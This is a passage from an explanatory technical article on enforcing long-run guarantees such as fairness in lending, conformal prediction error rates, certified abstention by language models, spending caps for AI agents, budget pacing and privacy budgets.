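Demographic parity provably causes active harm if two conditions hold. First, the disadvantaged group's average score would fall if the bank lent to it at the rate it would choose for the other group. Second, the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population that the bank sets the common rate mainly to suit the majority.

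Liu and colleagues also ran the model on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003, with Black people as 18% of the population and White people as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and demographic parity didn't lower that average. Equal opportunity didn't lower it in either case. But if the bank already accepts a larger share of the good borrowers in the disadvantaged group than in the other, equal opportunity can lead it to make fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

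An energy shield could do more harm than the bank in this model because it picks among refused applicants at random. The bank instead lowers its threshold and accepts the strongest applicants it had previously refused, who are more likely to repay on average.

The results depend on how accurate the scores are. If the scores understate how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, the bank refuses too many people who would benefit, and parity is more likely to help. The results also depend on the assumption that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. If being refused credit makes someone worse off, that is a reason to lend more.

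Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations by D'Amour and other Google researchers that extend the lending model. They found that giving both groups equal opportunity at every step doesn't equalize it over the whole simulation, because the number of good borrowers in each group changes along the way. Decisions that are fair within each quarter can be unfair overall for the same reason.

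People may also change their behavior. Acceptance can give them the means to become better qualified, or it can reduce their motivation to stay qualified. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, a study at the NeurIPS 2020 conference found that fairness constraints help only if the first effect is stronger. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated refusals they consider unjust. A shield that counts only applicants could miss this, since two groups can have equal acceptance rates while members of one stop applying.

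One alternative is to target the later outcome. Liu and colleagues propose lending so as to improve the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example above, the bank would stop at 30 loans to group A, whatever the rate in group B. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that limits the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term impact. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) presents a method for choosing a policy according to the stable state it leads to. These methods need a good model or good data on how decisions affect people, while a shield for acceptance rates only needs to count the applicants and acceptances in each group.

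## How can an error rate be held at a chosen level?

An enforcer can't control an error rate as directly as an acceptance rate, because it can't identify in advance which predictions will be wrong. But it can make predictions more cautious. A program can give a price range instead of a single price, list several possible diagnoses instead of one, or decline to answer. Caution reduces errors but makes the output less useful, so a good method is only as cautious as the chosen error rate requires.

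### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, so 90% coverage means a 10% error rate.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, and its owner wants price ranges with 90% coverage. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

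1. Set aside 99 past sales that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set.
2. Calculate how far the model's prediction was from the true price in each sale.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, for example $40,000.
4. For each new house, report the predicted price plus or minus $40,000.

The range misses the true price only if the model's error on the new house is larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. If the new sale is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest.

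This works even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wider. But the sales must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 sales is equally likely. This is true of independent sales from the same market, unless prices are rising.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if the data are exchangeable and a program reruns full conformal prediction after each new observation, its errors at different times are independent, even though it keeps reusing the same data. If each prediction has a 10% chance of error, the observed error rate over 1,000 predictions therefore falls between about 8% and 12% in 95% of runs.

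### Adaptive conformal inference

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for the next prediction, but a method can still guarantee it on average over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, started this line of research. Their method, ACI, adjusts its caution after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the error rate the program passes to conformal prediction at step t. A lower αₜ gives a wider set. The term errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

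The proof that the average error reaches the target is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the program outputs a set with every possible answer. That set can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the program outputs an empty set, which always misses, so αₜ falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

αₜ₊₁ at t = T: α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses),

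and rearranging this gives

observed error rate − α = (α₁ − final value) / (γT).

The numerator can't grow beyond a fixed size, so the difference shrinks to zero as T grows, even if an adversary chooses the data. FairCo's disparity between groups shrinks in proportion to 1/t because FairCo also keeps an accumulated total within fixed limits.

If α₁ is 0.1, the numerator is at most 0.905 in size, so the observed error rate differs from the target by at most 0.905 / (0.005 × T) = 181/T. This bound is about 0.018 after 10,000 predictions, but about 0.18 after 1,000, which only limits the error rate to between 0 and 28%.

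The same proof gives a tighter limit on excess errors. Since αₜ starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, there can be at most 21 more misses than the target allows. The error rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 predictions. After 100 predictions it could still be as high as 31%, and the first 23 could all be wrong, so a clinic that uses the program for only a few dozen patients gets almost no protection.

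A larger step size shortens this period but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, but three misses in a row push αₜ from 0.1 to below 0, so the next set contains every possible answer. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out that a constant step size keeps coverage fluctuating even when the data never change, and prove that beyond a certain point tighter control of the average always involves a trade-off.

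Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock volatility, with a target of 90% coverage and a model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days. They show four of the 12 stocks, chosen because ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage dropped far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 90% chance of being covered, and ACI also did well on the other eight stocks. But a stock's price is known the next day, and when outcomes arrive later, as with loans, ACI's corrections are delayed too.

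### The everything-or-nothing objection

A method can have the right average coverage without making useful predictions. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ignores the data completely. For a 10% error rate, it outputs the set of all possible answers nine times, then an empty set once, and repeats. The number of misses is always within 0.9 of the target, so the error rate after T predictions is within 0.9/T of 10%, which is about 200 times tighter than ACI's bound of 181/T. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" in its tests as a warning against judging methods by coverage alone.

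ACI does use the data, but its guarantee doesn't rule out similar behavior. Gibbs and Candès call the criticism natural in a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023). They acknowledge that αₜ could swing between values that are too high and too low, so that the errors merely cancel out.

Researchers have responded by adding requirements that the trivial method does not meet. Bastani and colleagues require the right coverage separately at each level of caution. The trivial method fails at both of its levels, because its coverage is 100% when it outputs everything and 0% when it outputs nothing. Their algorithm also guarantees the right coverage within each group of people that the user specifies. The groups may overlap, so the guarantee can hold for women, people over 60 and women over 60 at the same time.

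The guarantee is weaker for rare combinations. If a group and a level of caution occur together in n of T predictions, the coverage error is around 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 400 and T = 10,000, that is about 0.05, whereas the best earlier bound, √T/n, gives 0.25. With n = 25, the error could be 0.2.

Another approach is to penalize sets that are too wide or too narrow. For a 10% error rate, the pinball loss is 10% of any unnecessary width or 90% of any shortfall. Suppose the house price model is always wrong by exactly $100,000, and the widest possible range is plus or minus $200,000. The trivial method has a loss of $10,000 for each full range and $90,000 for each empty one, or $18,000 on average. A constant range of plus or minus $100,000 has no loss. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a calculation of this kind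 to show that the trivial method does badly despite its perfect coverage.

Gibbs and Candès's 2023 method uses this loss to choose ACI's step size. It runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes, gives more weight to those with a low recent loss, and picks one at random according to the weights. The guarantee applies to every stretch of time of a given length, so good results in one stretch can't offset bad results in another. Gibbs and Candès argue that the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues reacts too slowly to sudden changes because it gives old data too much weight. Gibbs and Candès found no sign of the harmful swings in their own tests on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts.

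The strictest reply is to assess each prediction separately. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) measure how far the probability of coverage, given all past data, is from the target at each step, and add up the differences. The trivial method is off by 0.1 when it outputs everything and by 0.9 when it outputs nothing, so its total grows by an average of 0.18 per prediction. Their algorithm discards old calibration data when it detects signs of drift. Its total is nearly the lowest possible, but only if the observations are independent of each other, an assumption ACI doesn't need.

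Faster recovery can also make sets smaller. When a new observation arrives, ACI usually leaves its list of past errors unchanged. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all these errors with the current model. This made ranges up to about 30% narrower in their tests. The method is practical only for certain types of models, since most would need retraining many times.

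### Language models that abstain

A language model usually has to give one answer, so a set of possible answers is often of little use. A common alternative is to let the model abstain when its confidence is low, with the aim of limiting the error rate among the questions it answers. Confidence can be measured by the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

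Developers calibrate a confidence threshold using questions with known answers. They run the model on the questions, sort its answers by confidence, and count the errors above each possible threshold. The lowest threshold that meets the target error rate lets the model answer the most questions.

A threshold can meet the target on the calibration questions by luck, so the test uses an upper limit on the true error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose the model would answer 400 calibration questions at some threshold and get 40 wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for such counts, gives an upper limit of 12.8% with 95% confidence, so the threshold passes for a target of 15% but not for 12%. Even with no errors, certifying a 5% error rate at the same confidence takes at least 59 answered questions.

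Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by luck, so the total risk is no larger than the risk of a single test.

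### Average error and particular thresholds

Some calibration methods limit the error rate only on average. If many companies each set a threshold using their own calibration questions, the error rate across all their answers would meet the target, but some companies' thresholds would still be too loose. Confidence bounds limit the risk that a given company's threshold is too loose.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compared both types of method. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, on questions about a text (CoQA) and medical multiple-choice questions (MedMCQA). They divided the data into calibration and test questions in 100 different ways, with a target error rate of 15%. The averages over both models and datasets were:

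| How the threshold was chosen | Error rate among answers | Questions answered | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error count | 16.5% | 61% | 66% |
| LEC | 14.7% | 56% | 22% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 12.1% | 45% | 2% |

Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) adds one imaginary error to the count and picks the loosest threshold that still meets the target. Its error rate met the target on average but exceeded it in about one split in five. The Clopper–Pearson bound nearly eliminated such failures, but the share of questions the model answered was 11 percentage points lower than with LEC. Lin and Dong's own method fell between the two. But the rule they print would reject every answer at this target unless several answers tied for the highest confidence, so their results presumably come from a different version of the rule.

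LEC doesn't always meet its target, even on average. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with 25 calibration questions and a target of 20%, where the exact error rate is 20.8%. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes favors thresholds that passed by luck, and adding one imaginary error isn't always enough to make up for this.

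A new method, proposed as a safer alternative to LEC, starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it only by a limited amount. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, four Qwen models using this method with a target error rate of 20% answered between 61% and 78% of questions, with error rates of 8% to 9%. With LEC, they answered at least 95%, with error rates of 16% to 20%. On TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts, the models answered only 0.4% to 39% of questions with the new method. Learn-then-test, an older approach that also offers the stronger guarantee for a particular threshold, kept more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. The new method therefore has little practical advantage so far.

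Even with a perfectly calibrated threshold, the number of errors users see will vary. If the true error rate is 10%, a batch of 100 answers will contain more than 10 errors about 42% of the time. ACI limits the observed number of errors, but only loosely in short runs.

### Guarantees for every recalibration

Many organizations keep collecting calibration data. A hospital might add newly checked X-rays every week and update its threshold each time. A pointwise guarantee, such as the one from the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies to a single calibration set, so it doesn't cover all of these updates together.

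*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a method with this guarantee: with a chosen probability, such as 90%, the true error rate stays at or below the target after every update, however long the updates continue. By contrast, ordinary conformal prediction with 500 calibration examples and a 10% target has a 48% chance of producing sets whose true error rate is above 10%.

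The method works by demanding a safety margin on the calibration data. The table shows the highest error rate it accepts there for a 10% target, calculated from the paper's formulas, with 90% confidence in the last two columns:

| Calibration examples | On average | For one calibration set | For all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

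To cover all updates with 1,000 examples, the method can accept at most 66 calibration errors instead of 76. The difference gets smaller as the data grow. With fewer than 53 examples, the method can only output sets containing every possible answer. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this type can shrink substantially faster than theirs, because the true error rate would then exceed the target again and again. The same reasoning applies to repeated checks of a fair coin.

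In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the method needed only slightly more calibration data to produce sets as small as those of the weaker methods. The method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, or that the user knows exactly how they differ. It also requires that more caution never increases the measured error. The error rate among answered questions doesn't meet this condition, because abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly raises it. The method could limit wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, but this is a weaker requirement. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a 10% error rate by that measure.

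### When no certificate is possible

If a model makes too many mistakes, no threshold can meet the target without a lot of abstention. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and the target is 10%. Even with perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong, it would have to abstain on 34 questions, leaving 6 errors among 66 answers. Kotte gives the general formula. If μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target, the model must abstain on at least

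(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions. The formula assumes the best case, in which every question the model skips is one it would have gotten wrong.

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. For a 10% target, the models without abstention had these average error rates, which determine the minimum abstention:

| Task | Error rate | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
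| Extracting data in a fixed format | 3% | 0% |
| Humanities questions (MMLU) | 33% | 26% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44% | 38% |
| Search engine questions (NQ Open) | 80% | 78% |

Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, the best method could certify only 80, or 11%. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Stronger models make fewer errors, so they could be certified more often, but the formula still applies to any task that is hard for them.

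Real confidence scores are far from perfect, so a model usually has to abstain on more questions than the minimum. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model got 44% of English questions wrong. The formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 38% for a 10% error rate, but the model had to abstain on about 80% of questions, which brought its error rate down to 9.8%. In Arabic, it got 57% wrong, and even among the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, 35% were wrong.

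An overall certificate can also hold while some groups have high error rates. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of groups, such as easy and hard questions. The researchers also calibrated separate thresholds for each group and divided the tolerated risk among the groups. On a set of school science questions, this eliminated the violations for two of three models, but the share of questions those two models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, some models stopped answering altogether.

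Certificates are least reliable when the questions change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. ACI did no better at any of the seven step sizes tested. This is weak evidence against ACI because the paper's update rule lowers the confidence threshold after errors, so the model would answer more questions when it should answer fewer.

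Independently of these experiments, Kotte proves that no method that ever answers can guarantee the error rate among its answers if the system learns whether it was right only when it answers and the questions can change in any way. The system can't discover that a new kind of question is too hard until it has answered some. Similarly, a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. When Kotte's monitor received the correct answer to every question, including those it had skipped, it kept all 16 transfers within the limit by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. In practice, someone therefore has to check the questions the model declined to answer.

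## How can a spending limit be kept over a whole run?

Money is easier to track than errors, because the cost of an action is usually available soon after a program takes it. But overspending can't be undone, so an enforcer has to allow or block each purchase beforehand, based on what it might cost.

### Reserving money before each call

An AI agent calls a language model many times and pays for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads or writes. The program that runs the agent can't know how long an answer will be, but it can set a maximum length. It can then enforce a hard cap in four steps:

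1. Calculate the most the call could cost.
2. Reserve that amount, or refuse the call if the balance doesn't cover it.
3. Make the call.
4. Settle the difference by recording the actual cost and releasing the rest of the reservation.

Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens costs at most $0.10, so the program reserves that amount before the call. If the answer has only 400 tokens, the call costs $0.06 and the program releases the other $0.04.

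Reservations matter most when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose it has spent $0.84 of a $1 cap and starts two calls at the same time, each of which could cost up to $0.10. If each call only checks the balance, both read a balance of $0.16 and go ahead, and the total can reach $1.04. With reservations, the first call reserves $0.10 and leaves $0.06, so the second has to wait. If the first call ends up costing $0.06, the balance is $0.10 and the second can start. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step, because otherwise both calls could read the same balance before either makes its reservation.

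Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error with three parallel calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, each costing 23 units against a cap of 60. When the calls only checked the balance, all three went ahead and spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. When the program reserved 31 units per call, it allowed one call and refused the others, since two reservations would have needed 62. It never overspent, but it used only 23 of its 60 units.

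High estimates leave budget unspent in longer runs too. In another of Khan's tests, an agent with a $0.05 cap completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only $0.0404. Its reservations averaged 5.6 times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own software brings reservations close to the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

The cap can also fail if the provider raises prices during the run, underreports usage, or charges more for an answer than the maximum length implies. According to Khan, this last problem affects reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the length limit doesn't cover. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models.

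A crash can interrupt the process between the call and the settlement, leaving it unclear whether the provider did the work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each action and reserves its budget before sending it. After a crash, the system marks unclear outcomes as unknown and doesn't automatically repeat those actions, because repeating them could mean paying twice.

### What causes overruns

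Khan also cataloged budget overruns by AI agents in 21 open-source projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code and users report problems. Searches for terms such as "infinite loop" and "token limit" produced 167 candidates. Khan kept 110, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. In most of the others, developers acknowledged that their software lacked a working spending limit, or users asked for one. The largest loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days.

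Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 |
| Inputs that keep growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Several agents spending from one budget | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough, since a second person who sorted the reports agreed only moderately with the first. The catalog also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for failures.

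Developers can enforce a budget at three layers, which would have helped with different causes:

- **Before the program runs.** Khan wrote a budget tool in the programming language Rust that makes the compiler reject any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. This rules out the error with parallel calls, and it gives software without a budget feature a reliable one.
- **While the program runs.** A cap that reserves money before each call would have limited the loss from all eight causes. It doesn't fix a retry loop, but it turns an unlimited bill into a failed task. It is weaker against wrong cost figures, because the settlement relies on them. A program can avoid this by charging every call at its maximum.
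- **In the payment system.** A payment gateway can refuse further requests once an account is empty, whatever the cause, but it can't stop a request that is already under way.

Many existing tools check the cost only after each call, so one call can exceed the cap. Others limit the number of steps instead of the cost. In one of Khan's tests, spending under such a limit reached about 14 times the intended cap. A correctly written Python counter prevented overspending as well as the Rust tool did, so the compiler's main benefit is that developers can't forget a safeguard.

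### How well agents predict their costs

An agent that hits its spending cap halfway through a task has usually wasted the money. If it could predict this, it could stop earlier or ask for more. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models available in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then replayed it. At each step, they asked the model either to estimate a range for the remaining cost or to report that it could no longer finish within a given budget.

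On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. The cost ranges they predicted contained the true cost at most about half the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Although these warnings came late, stopping a run at the first prediction of failure still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It also lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the tokens used to make the predictions.

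Training helped more with yes-or-no predictions than with cost estimates. On the puzzles, a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success rose from about 26% to 90%, but its cost ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. A model trained on the warehouse task reached 79%. Skills learned on one task transferred poorly to others. An agent's own forecast can therefore help decide when to give up, but it's too unreliable to replace a cap.

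### Pacing by a price

A cap prevents overspending, but it doesn't direct money to the best uses. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) notes that advertisers can't take part in any more auctions once their budget is gone. An advertiser that spends a whole day's budget early in the morning could therefore miss better opportunities in the evening.

To spend well, a program has to consider how much money and time it has left. A $2 purchase may make sense with $50 left for ten decisions, but not with $3 left. If the probabilities of future opportunities are known, a program can calculate the best choice for every combination of money and time, much as the deadline shields do with counts of applicants. The number of combinations grows quickly when there are several resources.

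In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the remaining budget to guide an agent that explores several lines of reasoning. The agent scores each line and picks one at random, weighting each by its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget left. With scores of 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the higher-scoring line 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left. On four sets of questions that required several searches, this method with a small budget beat running many independent attempts with four times the budget.

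Ad platforms often use pacing algorithms, which *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) describes as scaling each bid by an adjustable factor to match a budget. The factor works like a price on money. The program buys only if an item's value is at least the price times its cost, and then updates the price:

new price = old price + step size × (amount spent − amount planned)

Suppose a program has $5 for ten opportunities that cost $1 each, so the plan is to spend $0.50 per step. With a starting price of 3 and a step size of 1, the price rises by 0.5 after each purchase and falls by 0.5 after each skipped item:

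| Step | Value | Price | Buy? | Total spent | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | Yes | $1 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | No | $1 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | Yes | $2 | $1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | No | $2 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.0 | Yes | $3 | $2.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | Yes | $4 | $3.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.0 | No | $4 | $3.50 |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5 | Yes | $5 | $4.00 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.0 | No money left | $5 | $4.50 |
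| 10 | 4 | 3.5 | No money left | $5 | $5.00 |

The price is 3 plus the amount by which spending is ahead of plan. The program buys items worth 23, while buying the first five would have brought in items worth only 14. Even with pacing, the program still needs the cap to block purchases in the last two steps. The starting price also matters. If it had been 1, the program would have run out of money after six steps, with items worth 18.

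With a fixed price of 4, the program would have bought the best five items, worth 26. Regret is the difference between the value of the best fixed strategy in hindsight and the value the program achieved, so the regret here is 3.

### Learning what to buy

In the example, the program knew each item's value before buying. Often it has to learn values and costs by trying things out, which uses up the budget. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) models this as a series of choices among m options. Each choice brings a reward and uses one or more resources, in amounts that vary randomly around unknown averages. The run ends when any resource runs out.

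The best strategy may be to mix options. Suppose two data services are equally useful and each allows 100 requests. A program can get 200 answers by alternating between them, but only 100 by always using the same one. One of the algorithms that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose therefore keeps a weight for each resource and chooses the option with the highest estimated reward relative to its weighted resource use. The estimates are deliberately optimistic so that the algorithm also tries options it knows little about.

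Compared with the best strategy for someone who knows all the averages, the expected loss is at most about

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B),

ignoring constants and logarithms. OPT is the expected reward of that best strategy, and B is the smallest budget. With ten options and both B and OPT equal to 1,000, the formula gives 200, or 20% of the possible reward. If B and OPT are both 100,000, it gives 2%. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

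This result assumes that the averages stay the same. If opportunities can change in any way, even a program that sees each item's value before buying can do badly. Suppose the budget covers five of ten purchases. The first five items are worth 1 each, and the last five will be worth either 2 each or nothing. If the program buys s items in the first half, its total is at least s below the best possible when the later items are good, and 5 − s below it when they are worthless. The larger of these losses is always at least 2.5. If the example is scaled up to T steps, the larger loss is at least T/4, so it doesn't shrink relative to the total.

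*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this "spend-or-save" dilemma by comparing the program only with strategies whose total spending always stays within a distance D of a chosen plan. If the program sees values and costs before each choice and can buy fractions of an item, its regret grows with D instead of T. In the example, a strategy that buys only in one half of the run departs from an even spending plan by up to T/4, which matches the unavoidable loss. A strategy that buys every second item never departs from that plan by more than 0.5, so the regret against it stays bounded however long the run. If the program learns values and costs only after each choice, its regret also includes a term that grows like √T.

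### Limits that allow temporary violations

Some limits allow a program to go over for a while and make up for it later. For example, a data center with an average power target of 10 megawatts can use 12 for an hour and then 8. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, call such requirements long-term constraints. In round t, the program makes a choice xₜ and then learns its loss fₜ(xₜ). A function g measures how far a choice is above the limit, so g(x) ≤ 0 means that x is allowed. Over T rounds, the program tries to keep two totals small:

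- Regret: the sum of fₜ(xₜ), minus the smallest total loss that any fixed, allowed choice would have had.
- Constraint violation: the sum of g(xₜ).

In the data center example, the violations are +2 and −2, so the net violation is zero. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) counts only the excess, which gives 2. Net violation suits an electricity bill, but excess violation is better for a power line that could overheat.

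A simple approach adds to the loss a fixed penalty for violations. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that for any fixed penalty, either the regret or the violation can grow in proportion to T. Their algorithm instead adjusts the penalty as violations accumulate, much like the price in the ten-step example.

If a total grows more slowly than T, its average per round shrinks to zero. The following guarantees for different kinds of limit ignore constants and logarithms, and the numbers in brackets are for 10,000 rounds:

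- For a fixed limit and net violation, Mahdavi and colleagues achieve regret of √T (100) with a violation of T^(3/4) (1,000). A modified version has no violation at the end, but its regret is T^(3/4).
- For a fixed limit and excess violation, Yi and colleagues achieve regret of √T (100) with a violation of T^(1/4) (10).
- For limits that vary randomly, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, achieve √T (100) for both regret and net violation, if some choice meets the limits on average with room to spare.
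- For limits that an adversary sets after each choice, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, prove regret of √T (100) with an excess violation of T^(1/3) (22) when each choice consists of two numbers.

The result for adversarial limits compares the program only with fixed choices that meet the limit in every round. A more natural comparison is with the best fixed choice that meets the limits on average. But earlier researchers proved that no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation small by that standard, as Castiglioni and colleagues explain. Their algorithm instead guarantees a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, minus a term that grows like √T. Here ρ is the margin by which some choice meets the limits, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. With a margin of 0.5, the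 guaranteed share is only a third.

### Average limits and limits in every run

A budget can also apply to the average over many runs. Constrained Markov decision processes, a standard model for planning under limits, usually require only that the expected total cost stay below a limit, so individual runs may exceed it.

Suppose an agent has $200 for 100 tasks and can use a cheap model for $1 per task or a strong one for $5. If it picks the strong model at random for 25% of tasks, its expected cost is $200, but it will spend more than that in about 45% of runs.

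An enforcer can keep every run within the limit by allowing the strong model only if the money left afterward would still cover the cheap model for all later tasks. The agent can then use the strong model at most 25 times, so the total never exceeds $200. On average it uses the strong model about 23 times, because runs that use it less early on don't compensate by using it more later.

A limit on average cost may be enough for a company that pays for thousands of runs from one account, since cheap runs offset expensive ones. It doesn't protect someone whose prepaid balance has to cover a single run. An enforcer can't confirm an expected cost from one run, just as it can't confirm a mean response time.

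Limits on each action are stricter still, especially if the program has to learn which actions are allowed. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give an algorithm that takes only actions that would be safe under every rule still consistent with the data. With high probability, it never breaks the true rule, but it needs at least one action known to be safe at the start. They also show that much of the difficulty disappears if the limit has to hold only on average.

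### Privacy budgets

Unlike dollar costs, privacy losses don't simply add up. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to each answer. A privacy loss of ε means that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%. Many noisy answers reveal more than a single answer does, so the data's owner sets a total budget and stops answering when it runs out.

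Adding up the losses gives a valid upper limit, but often a very cautious one. Each ε describes the worst case for one answer, and it is unlikely that nearly all answers will reveal that much about the same person. A standard result called advanced composition gives another limit for k answers, which may fail with a small probability δ:

√(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the two limits are:

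| Answers | Plain sum | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

With a budget of 10, the plain sum would allow 100 answers, while advanced composition would allow more than 200. The plain sum gives the better limit for only ten answers, however. Budgets for the estimated harm of an agent's actions also need a rule for combining separate risks.

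The formula assumes that the number of answers and the loss from each are fixed in advance. If they depend on earlier answers, the owner needs a privacy filter, an enforcer that blocks any answer that could push the total loss over the budget. The owner chooses ε before giving each answer, so the filter doesn't have to correct the total afterward.

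## Can the total risk of many AI agent actions be limited?

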